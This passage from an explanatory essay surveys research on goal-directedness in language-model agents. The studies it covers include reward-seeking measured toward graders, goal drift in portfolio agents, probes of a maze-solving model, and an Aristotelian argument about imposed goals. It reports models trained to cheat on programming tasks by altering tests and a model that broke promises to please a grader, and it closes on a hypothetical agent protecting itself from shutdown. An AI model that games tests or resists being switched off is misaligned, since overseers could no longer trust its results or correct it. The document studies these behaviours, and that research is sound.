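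The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had learned in training to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. In one, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader on the list-building choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The method failed to detect the leaning of a model trained to please users, which instead sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to the model's training rather than the measurement, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

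The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra training may also have altered the models in unintended ways. In the early checkpoint, for example, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, probably because both contained so much about honesty. None of this easily explains why the late checkpoint was so much more sensitive than the early one.

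The experiment doesn't show that approval is the model's ultimate goal. The researchers count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or pursues it to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible. Scheffler's cat raised the same difficulty, and in both cases a further experiment is needed to tell the possible goals apart. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to a range of situations, so a model that follows the grader in programming tasks may not do so in conversation.

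### Unwilling or unable?

An agent that misses its goal may lack the ability to reach it or may not be using the ability it has. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which scores a goal by how well it predicts behavior, runs the two together. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as

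GD = (*A* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*),

where *A* is the agent's average performance, *B* is the performance of random choices, and *C* is what the agent would achieve by using its abilities fully.

Researchers tested language models in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10 percent. The score was the model's gain over random pairs, divided by the gain it was capable of. In an invented example, random pairs average 15 centimeters, and a model that measures well enough to average 18 actually averages 17. It scores 2/3. A less capable model that could average only 17 scores 1 if it reaches that average, although its towers are the same height.

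To estimate *C*, the researchers tested each skill alone. Every model measured blocks more often when measuring was the whole task than when it was the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, generated a statement that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Most models scored below 1, and their ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task. A prompt urging the model to "really go for it" helped one model somewhat but did not bring it up to its full ability.

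Two of these tests bear on persistence. In one, each action had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared among the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built towers about as well under these conditions as their separate skills predicted. In the other test, a 15-block tower collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher elsewhere were generally more likely to rebuild, though the Gemini models were exceptions.

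Unlike a record of successes, the method can give a system a score of 1 even when it falls short of its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, otherwise skeptical of such measures, grants that the method could in theory deal with a stone that has no ability to move. But the method assumes that the short tasks show a model's full ability, and it measures effort only toward the goal in the prompt. A model that also learned in training to keep its answers short might score poorly because it was pursuing the goal of brevity well. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, so the scores now matter less than the method.

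### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues combined tests of behavior with a search for the goal inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, mazes written as text, with sides of 7 to 15 squares. The model could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time. It did worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls. With no walls, every step it took was on a shortest path, but in the densest mazes only about two thirds were.

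The researchers then mirrored the mazes, rotated them, flipped them along a diagonal, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This is evidence of plasticity, because the model reached the goal from new positions by new routes rather than relying on a habit such as going right. The CoinRun agent would have failed such a test. But the researchers didn't move the goal or block the path while the model was on its way, so the result is little evidence of persistence.

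In mazes with a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted steps were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short paths, it favored the path with a key on it. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. If so, its training, rather than its prompt, gave it a weak tendency to seek keys, which resembles the behavior of the agent that hoarded them.

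Probes are small networks trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The best probe identified the contents of about 70 to 75 percent of the maze's squares and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. This coarse map helps explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58 percent of the steps that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze shown by the probe's map. The model may often have been moving toward the goal using a partly incorrect representation of the maze.

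Probes could also predict the model's next step, with 42 percent accuracy before the model reasoned about the maze in writing and 66 percent afterward. Guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. The map became harder to read after the reasoning.

Okasha suggested that goal-directed processes might share an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. The probes support the first half. Arghal and colleagues tested the second half by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model's own position was different. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, which is almost the same as showing it the other maze. Because a probe can find information that the model does not use, it remains open whether this map guides the model's steps. If it does, it would also be a better candidate for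 Mayr's foreseen end point than anything in the weights, although it exists only while the model is running.

### What happens in long tasks

Current agents work for hours, which gives a task many more chances to go wrong. *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026) had agents build browser games in runs of around a thousand model calls. Several times in each run, software replaced the record of earlier work with a shorter version, so an agent could easily have lost track of its assignment. Over full runs, the agents still scored between 96 and 100 percent for staying on their goal. On large tasks, gpt-6.1-sol's score for keeping to its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent near the end, but its score for the goal stayed at 100, and nearly all the unplanned work still served the game. Braithwaite used the term "plasticity" for this kind of behavior, in which the route changes but the goal stays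 the same.

AI agents keep a goal more easily than they reach it. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed agents during long, realistic tasks without changing the task's goal, and performance consistently fell. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave 15 leading models 77 command-line tasks, and one of the main difficulties was sustaining useful work and preserving progress. Both results are consistent with agents that keep pursuing their goals but cannot always make up for what goes wrong. Nagel required a system to compensate for disturbances only within limits, so a lower success rate shows that those limits are narrow in places, not that the agents have no goal.

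The kind of disturbance an agent faces matters. *Technical Report* (2025) described language models that managed a simulated stock portfolio while messages urged them to abandon their assigned goal. All of them drifted from it to some degree. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models whose goal was to make a profit while the messages pressed them to cut emissions. Except for the older GPT-4o-mini, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

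Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already steered off course. Some of the models that had resisted every message now continued the drift. Others identified the right goal in their reasoning but did not get the portfolio back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Most of the models could therefore hold the goal of profit but could not reliably return to it, which in Heylighen's terms means that the takeover put them outside the basin of attraction.

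Another possible explanation for the failures is that the models treated the record of the run so far, which is part of an agent's input, as evidence of what they should be doing. When the researchers changed the goal in the prompt halfway through a run, the standard versions of Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing the old one. If the program includes both the prompt and the record, it may contain two conflicting end points. Mayr's definition doesn't specify which one is the goal, but we can identify it from the model's behavior.

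Some failures are harder to describe as the pursuit of any goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, discusses a 2025 test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of useless behavior and rarely recovered. The amount of text the model had to track did not seem to explain these failures. Like an animal that freezes to death, such an agent is goal-directed for a time and then stops being so.

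*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no general criterion for whether an agent has kept its goal. The most careful test designs resemble Nagel's definition. *DiMuRe* (2026) includes a test that disturbs a robot's task partway through in one of nine ways, such as tipping over an object, without changing the instruction. The test records separately whether the disturbance had a physical effect and whether the robot finished. This is useful because the robot has nothing to compensate for if the disturbance would not have ended the goal state even if the robot had not responded.

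### Imposed goals

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) argues that an AI system's ends are not its own, however rich its behavior becomes. Aristotle held that a natural thing has a source of change within itself, whereas an artifact, as an artifact, does not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, but its purpose comes from the people who make and use it. Fourie treats AI systems as complicated artifacts. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but design, training and deployment impose the system's ends from outside.

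This view easily accounts for an agent whose goal comes from a prompt. If someone replaces "maximize profit" with "minimize emissions", many models will switch at once, much as a thermostat adopts a new setting. Under autonomy theory, too, the goal is not the agent's own, because making a profit does nothing to maintain the processes that make up the agent. The same applies to the CoinRun agent, which is no worse off after training if it never touches another coin.

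It is harder to say who imposed the goal of going right, because the researchers rewarded the agent for getting coins and would have preferred one that looked for them. Similarly, no one at OpenAI asked for a model that breaks promises to please a grader. Fourie can answer that an artifact may work according to its actual structure and against its makers' intentions, and that an AI system has ends at several levels, from training to its users' wishes, which can conflict. That describes Højmark and colleagues' results well, but "imposed" then means only that people built the process that produced the goal. Natural selection imposed a bird's goals in the same sense, and we don't usually conclude that the bird has none of its own.

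Fourie's better reason is that AI systems lack an inner source of change. An oak grows, feeds itself and makes more oaks, while a network's weights change only when somebody trains it. This difference is real, but it concerns how the system exists rather than how it pursues anything. Fourie accepts that AI systems can have feedback loops and even modify themselves within limits people set, so a system that chose when and how to retrain itself would challenge the argument more.

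Ferreira instead defines an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization specifying what it may do on someone's behalf. Its goals can still have come from outside. By this definition, a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, but a coding agent working for a developer is not. This is a sensible way to decide who is accountable for an agent's behavior, but it does not answer Jonas's question of whether anything is at stake for the agent, because revoking a mandate changes nothing inside the agent.

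Fourie also uses Aristotle to explain why an AI system might pursue things that nobody asked for. Aristotle called something hypothetically necessary when an end requires it, as a house requires bricks and beams. Similarly, a long task in a place where resources are scarce may require getting resources, whether or not a designer thought of it. Fourie concludes that people should manage such subgoals, for example by shortening the period over which a system plans, rather than expect to eliminate them like bugs. The argument doesn't show that an agent will pursue what its task requires. A fire needs oxygen without seeking it, and some of the models in the block world needed more measurements and did not take them. GPT-OSS-20B, however, did fetch the key when a door made it necessary.

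An AI agent might one day protect itself because it could not finish its task if someone switched it off. It would resemble an organism more closely than a torpedo does, and we could test its self-protection for plasticity and persistence like any other behavior. But Jonas derived an organism's other goals from its basic goal of existing, whereas this agent would keep itself running only to finish its task.
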